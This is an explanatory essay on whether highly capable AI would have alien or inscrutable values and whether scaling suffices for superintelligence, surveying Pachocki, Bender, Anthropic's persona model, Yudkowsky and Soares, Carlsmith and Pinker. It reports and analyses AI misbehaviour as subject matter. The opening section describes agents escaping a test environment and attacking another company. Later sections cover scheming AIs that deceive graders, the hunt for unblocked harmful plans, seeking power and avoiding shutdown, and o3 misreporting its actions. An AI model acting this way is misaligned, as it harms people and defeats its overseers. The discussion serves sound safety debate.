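# Whether very capable AI would be alien and inscrutable, and how far the case for superintelligence rests on scale

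## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

Language models are computer programs that learn to predict text by training on a very large body of human writing. Developers train them further to answer questions, write software and carry out research, and the strongest models now exceed most people at mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about what kind of thing these models are, and more sharply about superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Arguments about superintelligence tend to conflate three questions: whether it would be alien to us, whether people could understand it, and whether larger versions of today's models would be enough to produce it.

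Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, discussed all of this in *An Alien Mind*, an essay that OpenAI published on September 6, 2026. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune magazine reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) that the company had just begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Some weeks earlier, he wrote, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of a testing environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

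Pachocki argues that progress in machine intelligence comes mainly from compute, the number of arithmetic operations developers use to train or run a model. OpenAI's researchers came to believe this around 2017, after several projects kept improving as they grew, and the company sought far more hardware than it had planned on. Pachocki acknowledges that people also invented better algorithms, but sees them "largely as discoveries along the path of scaling", because researchers with more compute tend to be the ones who find them.

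The next claim is that training uses all that compute to repeat a simple optimization step an enormous number of times, so AI is "grown more than designed" and nobody writes down the resulting mechanism. Researchers can study small parts of it, much as neuroscientists study parts of a brain, but "its overall action evades a description we can fully understand". Pachocki infers that the resulting intelligence is not directly comparable to human intelligence. It may be far ahead of people on some abilities and behind on others, and it becomes very useful or very dangerous once it is ahead on enough of them. Because such a different process produced it, "we cannot assume it adheres to human principles by default", or that it would extend those principles to new situations as a person would.

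Most of the essay is about what to do next. Pachocki separates goal alignment (whether a system tries to accomplish the task it is given) from value alignment (whether it holds to good principles when its instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar). The long-term worry is value alignment, because developers have no satisfactory theory of generalization, meaning how behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations. Pachocki adds that reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble is becoming less reliable, and concludes that no lab can responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Yet Pachocki also gives defence against other AI as the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly, which Kahn calls circular. The tension in the policy is real, but the claims about compute and alien minds don't depend on it.

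### Two rival views

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to the word "mind" in "alien mind". Bender and Gebru (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they usually combine, with no reference to what they mean. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, holds that today's larger chatbots still only manipulate linguistic form. She argues that readers make sense of any text by picturing an author with intentions, so with a chatbot they are "imagining a mind that isn't there". Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, advise people to describe these systems by what people build and use them to do, and to drop metaphors of cognition. By that standard, "alien" is as bad a description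 as "digital human". This report calls Bender's position the text-predictor view.

The main proponents of the human-derived view are at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that predicting human writing requires predicting people. To continue a story about two colleagues after the same job, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and believes. Training on text therefore produces many characters, or personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the one users talk to. Because the Assistant comes out of human writing, it should behave in largely human ways. For example, when the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors". A shorter post, Anthropic's *persona selection model*, puts the view more bluntly: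 "We wouldn't know how to train an AI assistant that's not human-like".

Pachocki and Bender agree that a language model is not much like a person, but disagree about whether it has a mind at all. The Anthropic researchers reject the point of agreement, but only for the Assistant, the character that the network produces. They leave open whether the network has aims of its own. They illustrate that possibility with a masked shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, which is inscrutable and playacts the friendly character for its own reasons. In the opposite picture, the network is like an operating system, which runs the character and has no stake in what the character does. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

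Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also concedes that these systems can simulate facets of human behaviour, and he counts persona selection among the methods developers use for alignment. But he considers the method fragile, because a model with decent-seeming thoughts can learn to bend them to reach its goal if it is trained hard enough on very difficult objectives. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied in *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (2026) that Anthropic's approach is better understood as sculpting a new character than as selecting an old one. Pachocki and the Anthropic researchers both use the word "grown" but draw opposite conclusions from it. Much of their dispute is about how much of what models inherit from humans survives further training.

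### How developers make a language model

A language model reads and produces tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a vocabulary that developers fix in advance. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, the larger models have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens and the smallest has 64,256, so the smallest breaks the same text into more pieces. The model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The K2-Horizon models have from about 0.9 billion to about 376 billion parameters, not counting the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that it uses only 104 billion of them on any one token, because each token passes through 16 of the network's 896 specialized blocks.

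Pretraining comes first and uses the most text. The model receives a passage and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes an error, normally −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If *p* was 0.5, the error is about 0.69; if *p* was 0.01, it is about 4.6. The program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, then moves on to more text. This is the simple step in Pachocki's description. The smallest K2-Horizon model was trained on about 5 trillion tokens this way, then on about 0.6 trillion more in a "mid-training" stage with longer passages.

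Suppose a web page in the training data contains the problem 347 × 28 and the start of a worked solution. Marks and colleagues argue that to assign a high probability to the right digits, a model needs to have learned the procedure for multiplication, even though nobody tells it to learn arithmetic. Much of the disagreement between Bender and her opponents is about whether this counts as understanding.

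Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. If the document is a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, with the last reply missing, the base model will write a plausible reply. Researchers made a rudimentary assistant in 2021 by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. Developers now train the model further, adjusting its parameters so that the assistant's replies better fit their preferences. All such later training is called post-training.

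Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and the training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), for example, researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters to control a robot by writing code. The model received an instruction and some camera images, wrote out its reasoning, and then wrote Python code. A program ran the code and returned the results, including any new images the code had requested, and the model continued from there. In each round of training, the model attempted 16 task instances 8 times each, and the researchers compared each attempt's score with the average for its group of 8. The training made all the tokens in an above-average attempt more likely, in both the reasoning and the code, and those in a below-average attempt less likely. The researchers supplied no demonstrations of how to do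 the tasks.

A reasoning model's chain of thought is the text it writes for itself before it answers or acts. An agent is a model that works in a loop, calling tools such as code and reading the results.

Pretraining pushes a model toward what people wrote, while reinforcement learning pushes it toward whatever scores well, whether or not a person would have done it that way. Pachocki's doubts about persona selection concern reinforcement learning. Developers can't always predict what this training will do. When the K2-Horizon developers applied their mathematics training to the smallest model, its outputs lost their variety, a failure known as entropy collapse. The developers had to alternate mathematics with coding to get around it. Pachocki calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments and admits that the results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

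### What "alien" and "inscrutable" can mean

An alien system is one unlike humans in its concepts, reasoning, errors or values, and a system can easily be alien in one of these ways without being alien in the others. A pocket calculator is alien in its reasoning. It adds by switching patterns of binary digits through circuits, which is nothing like a person carrying the one, but engineers understand every step. A network that sorted photographs by a statistical regularity no language has a word for would have an alien concept, though it might still put the photographs in the same piles as a person would. A swindler understands honesty at least as well as the victim does, and a model could likewise have thoroughly human concepts, including a good grasp of human morality, yet pursue something no person would care about. The stock example is making as many paperclips as possible.

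Errors are harder to interpret, because one that looks alien can have a human source. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic cite a finding that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, sometimes reported having run code on its own MacBook Pro. People rarely make that mistake, but the researchers attribute it to the model drawing on the people in its training text, many of whom do own laptops. An odd mistake is therefore poor evidence of alien concepts or values until somebody works out where it came from.

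A system's workings, values or results are inscrutable if people cannot explain or predict them. The calculator's workings are alien but not inscrutable. Values can be inscrutable without being alien, as when a double agent's colleagues cannot tell for years which side the agent is on. Results can be inscrutable even if people perfectly understand the program that produced them. For example, a computer can check each line of a million-line proof, and each line may be trivial, but no mathematician can take in the whole proof or say why the theorem is true.

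Each kind of inscrutability can hold for now or in principle. People cannot yet explain most of what a large network computes. To show that they never could, someone would have to argue that no explanation exists that a person could follow, even with the help of tools and simplifications. Similarly, someone may find a shorter version of the million-line proof, and a double agent's loyalties may come out when an archive opens. Pachocki's remark that a network's overall action evades full description is about the network's workings, and is best read as a claim about the present. Pachocki doubts that researchers will soon have a good theory of generalization "at least without the help of more powerful AI", but is hopeful that they can make models easier to monitor.

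### How strong the claim is, and where scale comes in

People who call AI alien also make claims of different strength. The weakest is that a capable AI could be alien, which is hard to deny because nothing in the training procedure guarantees otherwise. A stronger claim is that it probably would be alien given the methods developers actually use, so it needs evidence about the systems those methods produce. The strongest is that it would necessarily be alien however it was built, so a single highly capable system with recognizably human concepts and values would refute it.

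By writing "cannot assume", Pachocki claims only what could be true. That supports the essay's practical conclusion but not its title. A developer who can't rule out a disaster has reason to test and to slow down, even if the disaster is unlikely. Kahn's summary of the argument, that AI is best understood as something akin to an alien lifeform, goes well beyond what the argument establishes.

Whether scale alone would produce superintelligence is a separate question from whether very capable AI would be alien, and the answer to one does not determine the answer to the other. A new algorithm might produce an alien superintelligence on modest hardware. Larger versions of today's models might be both superhuman and humane, or they might stop improving well short of superintelligence and still be quite alien.

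"Scale" also needs a definition, because developers can use more compute at different stages. They can use it for pretraining, with more parameters and more data, for reinforcement learning, or for letting a model write a longer chain of thought for each question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that improvements increasingly come from post-training techniques, in which it includes using more computing power when a model generates its output. Pachocki could therefore be right that compute drives progress, even if larger pretraining runs alone would not have been enough.

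Both sides could use one example in the essay to support their view. Pachocki recalls the night in mid-2023 when a project called RLSlow gave OpenAI's researchers confidence that they could scale the training of reasoning models. Somebody had to devise that training before anyone could scale it. Pachocki would presumably count it as a discovery made along the path of scaling, while a sceptic would call it a necessary idea that scaling had failed to produce. We would have to know whether researchers with enough compute would have found it anyway to settle which of them is right.

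## Arguments that a capable mind would have alien values

Pachocki's essay supports only the weak claim that a very capable AI could have values unlike ours. Philosophers and AI researchers had argued for that claim, and for much stronger ones, long before chatbots existed. The oldest arguments are about minds in general and would apply to any AI, however people built it. Later arguments are about how companies train AI now.

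### Any goal with any level of intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to the thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. That skill lets an agent predict the results of its actions and work out how to bring about a given outcome, but it does not settle which outcome to want. So an agent could become far better at planning than any human and still want what it wanted before, whether that is to cure diseases or to count grains of sand. The word "almost" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple program cannot store a complicated goal, and an agent that wanted above all to be stupid would soon make itself less intelligent.

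Some moral realists, who believe that moral facts hold regardless of what anyone thinks, reject the thesis. They argue that if pleasure really is worth pursuing, a sufficiently intelligent mind would notice this and pursue it. But even if there are moral facts, it is a further assumption that noticing them would motivate every mind, whatever it wanted before. Bostrom can also grant that a mind unmoved by morality is in some sense irrational, because such a mind could still be better than we are at planning, which is what would make it powerful.

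Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), came to a similar conclusion from biology in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008). People have to be able to have children with one another, so the complicated machinery of the brain, which takes many genes working together, must be nearly the same in everyone. The differences between people look large to us but cover only a tiny region of the space of possible minds. An engineer designing a mind is under no such constraint. In the same series of essays, Yudkowsky wrote that even if we count only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits, there are about 2 to the power of a trillion of them. A claim that at least one of these minds has a given property therefore has that many chances to be true, while a claim that all of them have it has that many chances to be false.

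Both arguments show only that a capable mind could have alien values, because neither depends on how anyone would build the mind. Engineers can build sound bridges even though most possible arrangements of steel would collapse under a lorry, because they don't choose an arrangement at random. The arguments also count against the claim that a capable mind must be alien. If any goal can go with high intelligence, then human goals can, and Yudkowsky's numbers make a sweeping statement like "all capable minds are alien" unlikely to be true.

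### Grown, not crafted

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, make a much stronger claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe AIs as "grown, not crafted", much as Pachocki does, but draw a more definite conclusion. *IABIED Book Review*, a long online assessment of the book, sets out the reasoning, which comes to roughly this:

1. Developers do not write an AI's motives. They adjust its parameters until its outputs score well.
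2. Only the outputs affect the score, so any motive that leads to high-scoring outputs can survive training.
3. Very many motives would lead to high-scoring outputs in training, and few of them are compatible with what people care about.
4. A superintelligence would have options unlike anything in its training, and there the motives would lead to different actions.
5. So a superintelligence built in anything like today's way would almost certainly want something alien to us.

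This is a claim about what is likely given current methods. In *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the subject, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) likewise write that a superintelligence is "very likely to pursue the wrong goals". Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes go further in the book. In one passage they call a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained", which drops the restriction to current methods and comes close to saying that those preferences would necessarily be misaligned. But they accept that someone could in theory engineer an AI with human values.

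Their main evidence is an analogy with evolution. In a story from the book, two aliens try to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. Natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes, so one alien predicts that humans will care about exactly that, eating only what nourishes them and having sex only to have children. The other predicts that humans will have drives that merely tended to accompany reproduction in the past, such as a taste for sweet food. The second alien is right. People eat sucralose, which is sweet and has no calories, and they use contraception. They now understand what selection favoured, but this has not made them want it.

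The analogy with evolution shows that an optimization process can produce a capable mind that doesn't share the process's objective. Whether training will do this to an AI depends on how much training resembles evolution. Joe Carlsmith (2025) points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that natural selection could not have made our ancestors want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. A language model, by contrast, learns from human text what people mean by honesty and harm before most of the training that shapes how it acts, so later training can build motives from those concepts. Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, admits that a model could understand honesty and be indifferent to it, and claims only that having the concept early makes the model more likely to care about honesty.

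Evolution also differs from training in that selection acts on genes, which set up a brain that then learns for a lifetime, while training directly adjusts the parameters that produce an AI's behaviour. The human case is milder than the slogan about contraception implies, since many people who use contraception also want children and love the ones they have. If AIs cared about people as much as people care about having children, we might be disappointed in them, but it's not obvious that everyone would die.

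### Counting the goals that fit

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know what a superintelligence would want, but they are sure it would want the wrong thing, mostly because they think few of the motives consistent with training are ours. The *IABIED Book Review* compares them to someone with a lottery ticket, who has no idea which number will come up but can be very confident of losing. Their book also has a story about intelligent birds who feel that a nest ought to contain a prime number of stones, about as strongly as most people feel that murder is wrong. Our own values might look just as arbitrary to another mind, and a process that wasn't carefully designed to produce them would be unlikely to do so.

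A 2022 experiment shows how several goals can fit the same training. Researchers trained an AI to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin, and always put the coin at the far end. The AI would have scored well whether its goal was to reach the coin, the end of the level, something yellow, or something round. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the AI still ran to the end of the level and seldom got the coin.

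We can write the counting argument as a formula. Suppose that *N* unintended goals fit the training data as well as the intended one does. Let *w*₀ be how strongly training favours the intended goal, and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ (with *n* = *N*) how strongly it favours each of the others. The chance of getting the intended goal is then

*w*₀ / (*w*₀ + *w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ).

If there are a million unintended goals and all goals have equal weight, the chance of getting the intended goal is about one in a million. If each of the million unintended goals instead has only a ten-millionth of the intended goal's weight, together they have a tenth of its weight, and the chance is 1/1.1, or about 91%. The lottery comparison holds only if every goal has the same weight, as every number in a lottery does.

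Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made this objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They were replying to the argument that AIs will probably scheme, meaning behave well in training in order to gain power later, because so many different goals would give them a reason to. They pointed out that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks don't work. For any set of labelled photographs, far more functions give the right labels for those photographs and nonsense for new ones than give the right labels for both. Networks can learn the useless functions, too, since researchers have trained them to memorize photographs with random labels. Yet networks trained on real labels usually do well on new photographs, so training evidently doesn't choose evenly among the functions that fit.

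Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He argued that they should have counted the settings of a network's parameters that produce a given behaviour, and that simple behaviours correspond to more settings than complicated ones. This would explain why networks generalize well. It also allows a better counting argument, in which training is more likely to produce the simplest goals that fit the data. If human values are as complicated as Yudkowsky and Soares describe, training might produce some simpler substitute.

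But simplicity depends on what the network has already learned. For a model that has read much of what people have written, "do what a decent person would do" may be a short instruction, even though spelling it out from scratch would take volumes. However, "do whatever the graders will approve of" is also short, and it scores at least as well in training. An AI with that goal would behave well until it could deceive or replace the graders. The real disagreement seems to me, and probably to most people on either side, to be about which goal training favours. Counting goals doesn't resolve this, so someone who thinks alien values are likely needs evidence from experiments on trained models.

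### Who controls the growing

Another objection is that the word "grown" is misleading. *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (roughly, "We mustn't let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes frighten us", 2026), a commentary published on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu, argues this against Pachocki. It points out that people write the formula for the error, filter the data, choose the optimization method, approve the budget, and decide when training stops and whether to release the result. A gardener bears only limited responsibility for a plant, because the seed and the weather come from nature, so calling AI "grown" excuses the engineers from part of their responsibility. The commentary adds that failing to explain something is different from failing to control it. Nobody can trace every cause of a financial crisis, but people don't conclude from this that markets are beyond human control and the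 exchanges must close.

The objection is right about the word. But even if nobody designed the mechanism, people may still be able to control the result. In CoinRun, the obvious remedy would have been to move the coin around during training, so that running to the end of the level no longer earned a high score.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't dispute that developers make all these choices, but they deny that the choices determine the AI's motives. A dog breeder can pick both parents, raise the puppies by hand, and still end up with a dog that bites a child who pulls its tail. Financial markets are also an awkward example for the commentary, since governments write the rules for banks and have still had plenty of crises they didn't want. To apply the CoinRun remedy to a superintelligence, developers would need to know beforehand which situations to put in the training data, and the power to stop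 training is useful only if they can tell that something has gone wrong.

### A capable mind with human values

A copied human brain would be a counterexample to the claim that capable minds necessarily have alien values. If engineers scanned a person's brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it as software, the copy would remember the person's childhood, love the same people and have the same scruples. It would also be a very capable AI if a computer ran it a thousand times faster than a living brain, because it would do nearly three years of thinking in a day.

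One objection is that a computer could never reproduce what a brain does. This is a minority view about physics and the mind, and anyone who claims that a capable mind would necessarily have alien values would have to prove that view. A mind living at such a speed, perhaps alongside thousands of copies of itself, might also gradually become strange, but nothing guarantees that it would. A third objection is that a copied brain doesn't count as AI. That narrows the claim to minds that engineers produce in some other way, and the alien values would then come from the method rather than from capability.

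Even if no one ever makes such a copy, the example shows that we have to ask which values a given way of building a mind makes likely. Emulation would copy a whole person, which pretraining and reinforcement learning do not, so the answer may be different for today's models.

### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks that people who fear superintelligence have misunderstood intelligence. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that being smart is not the same as wanting something, so there is no reason to expect a clever machine to want to take over the world. This is more or less the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom uses for the opposite purpose. Both Bostrom's conclusion that intelligence does not bring decency and Pinker's that it does not bring ambition follow from the thesis.

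Pinker repeated the point in a 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, mocking the idea that "an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, an online post about the debate, replied that Pinker seemed not to know about instrumental convergence, the thesis that the same means are useful for very different final goals. Whether an AI's goal is to cure cancer or to make paperclips, it will do better if it has more money and computers and if nobody switches it off, so it could seek power without any lust for it.

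Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues that the instrumental convergence thesis is too unclearly defined to yield real predictions, and that sweeping predictions made before there was anything to observe have a very poor record. Even if the thesis is sound, it concerns how an AI would pursue its goals and gives no reason to think those goals would be alien.

The argument resumed in September 2026, when Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined on the grounds that such debates are "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He stood by his view that most stories of AI doom are preposterous, starting with the paperclip maximizer that uses our bodies as raw material. In *Enlightenment Now*, he had objected to that story because a machine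 brilliant enough to conquer the world would hardly be stupid enough to misunderstand what we had asked for. This is a good objection to stories in which the machine misunderstands us, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a machine that understands us and has different goals.

In his letter, Pinker also accuses his opponents of treating intelligence as a single quantity that runs from animals through dull and clever humans up to an all-knowing superintelligence. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that his argument doesn't need such a philosophical claim. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that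 at some point the models will surpass humans. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a good argument for where.

Alexander also reviews Pinker's past predictions about AI. In 2022 GPT-3 could not reliably say how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then one more. Pinker guessed that larger models would keep making such mistakes, but GPT-4 did not. In 2023 Pinker doubted that the models would improve exponentially. Alexander notes that an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

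Alexander argues that intelligence is a single thing, citing studies that found a general factor of ability in rats and primates, like the one behind human IQ tests. He adds that the AI models that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events. The evidence from AI is weaker than it looks, since each generation of models had more compute and data than the last, which would raise all the scores together even if the abilities had little else in common. But Pinker has a poor forecasting record, since AI has become more intelligent, however intelligence is defined, each time he expected it to stall. The progress of the GPT models is weaker evidence against his point about experiments, because an AI that needs the result of a drug trial may have to wait for the patients, as human researchers do.

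None of this shows whether an AI's values would be alien. Pinker describes a mechanism that is strong in some areas and weak in others, which is close to Pachocki's own picture of AI.

Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in November with a much longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* It opens with AI 2027, a scenario that Alexander helped to write. In the scenario, a superintelligence waits until its makers believe they have solved alignment and later kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the probability of human extinction from AI between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody that awards points to both men, quotes Pinker as calling such figures "moods with decimal points". The criticism is partly fair, since no formula produced them. Still, Alexander's figures are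 far below the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares, although all three expect superintelligence and think it could have the wrong goals. They seem to disagree mostly about how often training would go wrong and whether people could recover when it did.

### Whether alien motives have to be dangerous

Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that AIs built by current methods have alien motives. Some of the model reasoning published by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for scheming, strikes him as creepy. But he disputes that disaster follows. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares also need the premises that the world such an AI would most like is worthless to us and that a superintelligence would be in a position to bring it about.

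Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong values could ruin the future if an enormously powerful AI optimized everything for them. Yudkowsky once imagined an AI with every human value except concern for conscious experience. It goes on making wonderful discoveries, but there is nobody to enjoy them. But this is a danger with what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign AI, one that people trust to run the future without correction. Carlsmith says developers should instead try to build AIs that follow instructions and refuse harmful actions.

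On this argument, an AI with alien motives can be safe in practice if it rejects harmful actions in the situations it actually meets. It doesn't need to share our hopes for the distant future to do that, because a refusal applies to the action in front of it. Carlsmith compares such an AI to image-classification software. Changes to a picture that would not fool any person can make the software misclassify it, so it clearly doesn't recognise images the way we do. Yet it can be reliable enough for real work, including on pictures unlike those in its training. Carlsmith also complains that pessimists count every case of bad behaviour by an AI in an unfamiliar situation as evidence for their view and don't count the cases of good behaviour against it.

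The argument is weakest in its comparison with image software, because a cat classifier does not search for the pictures it gets wrong. If a rule against harmful actions blocks the best plan of an agent with a long-term aim, the agent has a reason to look for the nearest plan that the rule does not cover, which safety researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy. If its idea of harm agrees with ours in a million ordinary cases but differs in a few peculiar ones, its planning will tend to lead it to the peculiar ones, and a more capable agent will find them faster. The habit of refusing harmful actions also comes from the same training that Yudkowsky and Soares distrust, and a single failure by a very powerful system might be irreversible. They agree with Carlsmith that an obedient AI is a better target for now than a sovereign one, but expect the attempt to fail.

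Carlsmith concedes most of this. He also grants that alien motives make the problem harder, since people will be worse at predicting how such motives apply to a new case. He hopes that AIs of intermediate ability could do much of the research on making their successors safe before anyone has to trust a system much smarter than people. He thinks it is "extremely dangerous" to depend on the refusals of smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives, and if developers do end up depending on them, he wants them to switch to another arrangement quickly.

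## The argument that language models only predict text

Everyone in the dispute about alien motives assumes that a capable AI would have motives of some kind. People who hold the text-predictor view deny that language models have any. They start from the uncontested fact that, in pretraining, developers train these models only to assign probabilities to the next token.

### What pretraining rewards

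The error on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. For a text of *n* tokens, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, pretraining minimizes the average

*L* = −(1/*n*) [ln *p*(*x*₁) + ln *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + ln *p*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)],

where *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁), for example, is the probability the model gave to the second token after reading the first.

Suppose, for simplicity, that only three tokens can follow the words "The capital of Australia is", and that a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.5, Sydney 0.4 and Melbourne 0.1. Its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next word, which is 0.69 for Canberra, 0.92 for Sydney and 2.30 for Melbourne. If people finished the sentence with Canberra 70 times, Sydney 25 times and Melbourne 5 times in the training text, the model's average error is 0.83. The lowest average that a model trained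 only on this sentence can reach is 0.75, which it gets by giving the three words probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the proportions in which people wrote them. A model that gave Canberra 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each would be more likely to name the right capital, but its average error would be 1.40.

Pretraining rewards a model for matching what people write, including their mistakes. Factual knowledge helps only as far as it helps to predict the text. But the best prediction also depends on what comes before the sentence. If the sentence names the capital of Australia, Canberra is nearly certain in an atlas, while Sydney becomes more likely on a muddled tourist's blog. A model can therefore reduce its error further by representing both the right answer and the kind of writer who would get it wrong.

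### The octopus and the parrot

The best-known form of the sceptical argument is in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by Bender and Alexander Koller, another computational linguist. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and replies to A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it, the octopus gets by with a vague compliment, because B has often sent those. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't give a useful answer.

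Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and the communicative intent a speaker uses it to express, which is usually about something outside language. A model trained only on text has access only to the forms, so on their account it cannot learn the relation. They predict that such a model would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They give the example of a model trained on a huge amount of Java code without any program's inputs or outputs, and argue that it would be unreasonable to expect this model to work out what a program does when it runs.

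A year later, Bender and Gebru summed up the argument in the phrase "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means working by probabilities. Most of their paper is about the problems with ever larger models, including energy use and the prejudices in internet text. But they also held that a language model's text has no communicative intent behind it, no model of the world, and no model of the reader's state of mind. They had some experimental evidence that models didn't understand language. Other researchers had changed tests of understanding to remove accidental clues in the questions, and shown that models of the time, such as Google's BERT, had scored well partly by using those clues.

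Bender and a co-author, Margaret Mitchell, both wrote about the phrase "stochastic parrot" again in 2026 (Salvaggio, 2026). Bender told IEEE Spectrum in June that she had never meant it as a label for all AI, only for large language models that generate synthetic text, according to AInauten News' *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"* (2026). In *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026), Mitchell explains that the phrase named a mistake in reasoning. People associate fluent language with intelligence, so they conclude that language models, which produce fluent language, are intelligent. Mitchell is right that this doesn't follow, but pointing out the mistake doesn't show that the models lack intelligence, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

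In her encyclopedia article of June 2026, Bender goes further, objecting that people who credit models with reasoning are extrapolating from a limited number of tests, without a theory of how the system gets right answers more often than chance. Her alternative hypothesis is that the model only captures how word forms are distributed in text and the people testing it interpret the result as reasoning. She put it more strongly in a 2024 lecture, saying that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". She also compared using a model to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, which reported the lecture.

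Bender is wrong if she means that a model's answers are no better than guesses. Someone guessing on ten four-option questions has about one chance in a million of getting them all right, and current models routinely answer sets like that correctly. If she means that no part of training is designed to make a model's answers true, she is roughly right about pretraining, as the Canberra example shows, but not about the reinforcement learning that follows it.

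### The assistant as a fictional character

In June 2026 the science fiction writer Ted Chiang applied the sceptical argument to chatbots in *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious*. A language model will write a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan if asked, and nobody thinks this brings either man back to life. If we change the speakers to a helpful AI chatbot and a user, the program is doing the same thing, so both speakers are still fictional characters. Suppose the program then stops whenever it is the user's turn, and a real person types the line. That person may feel that somebody is answering, but on Chiang's argument the chatbot is still a fictional character, like the Caesar in the first conversation.

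Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution, a document about how Claude should behave. Chiang calls it "an 84-page character sheet for a role-playing game" and says an automated process uses it to check the model's sentences and make them more consistent with the character. Chiang's description is close to the persona selection account of Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They infer that the Assistant will behave in largely human ways, while Chiang infers that it has no experiences. Both could be right, because a character could behave in those ways without experiencing anything.

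Chiang's argument is about consciousness, and he accepts that language models might be useful enough to change how people work. Whether a character is fictional matters less for what it can do than for whether it is conscious. A fictional Caesar can't conquer Gaul, but a fictional mathematician can write out a correct proof, and a fictional assistant with access to your computer can delete your files.

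Chiang also compares a chatbot to a Microsoft Word document. *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026) quotes him as saying that people who are open to the idea of conscious language models should be equally open to the idea that every Word document containing a conversation holds several sleeping minds. The comparison leaves out whatever wrote the conversation. A transcript of a phone call isn't conscious, but that doesn't show that the callers weren't.

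No conversation with a chatbot would change Chiang's mind. He compares such a conversation to a video of an astronaut orbiting Alpha Centauri. However sharp the picture, he would assume the video was fake until he had good evidence that people had reached Mars and then the outer planets. Before he took a conscious, talking machine seriously, he would want to see machines with bodies that could survive as well as a lizard, then cope with new situations like a mouse, and so on up through wolves and chimpanzees. He admits that this may not be the only route.

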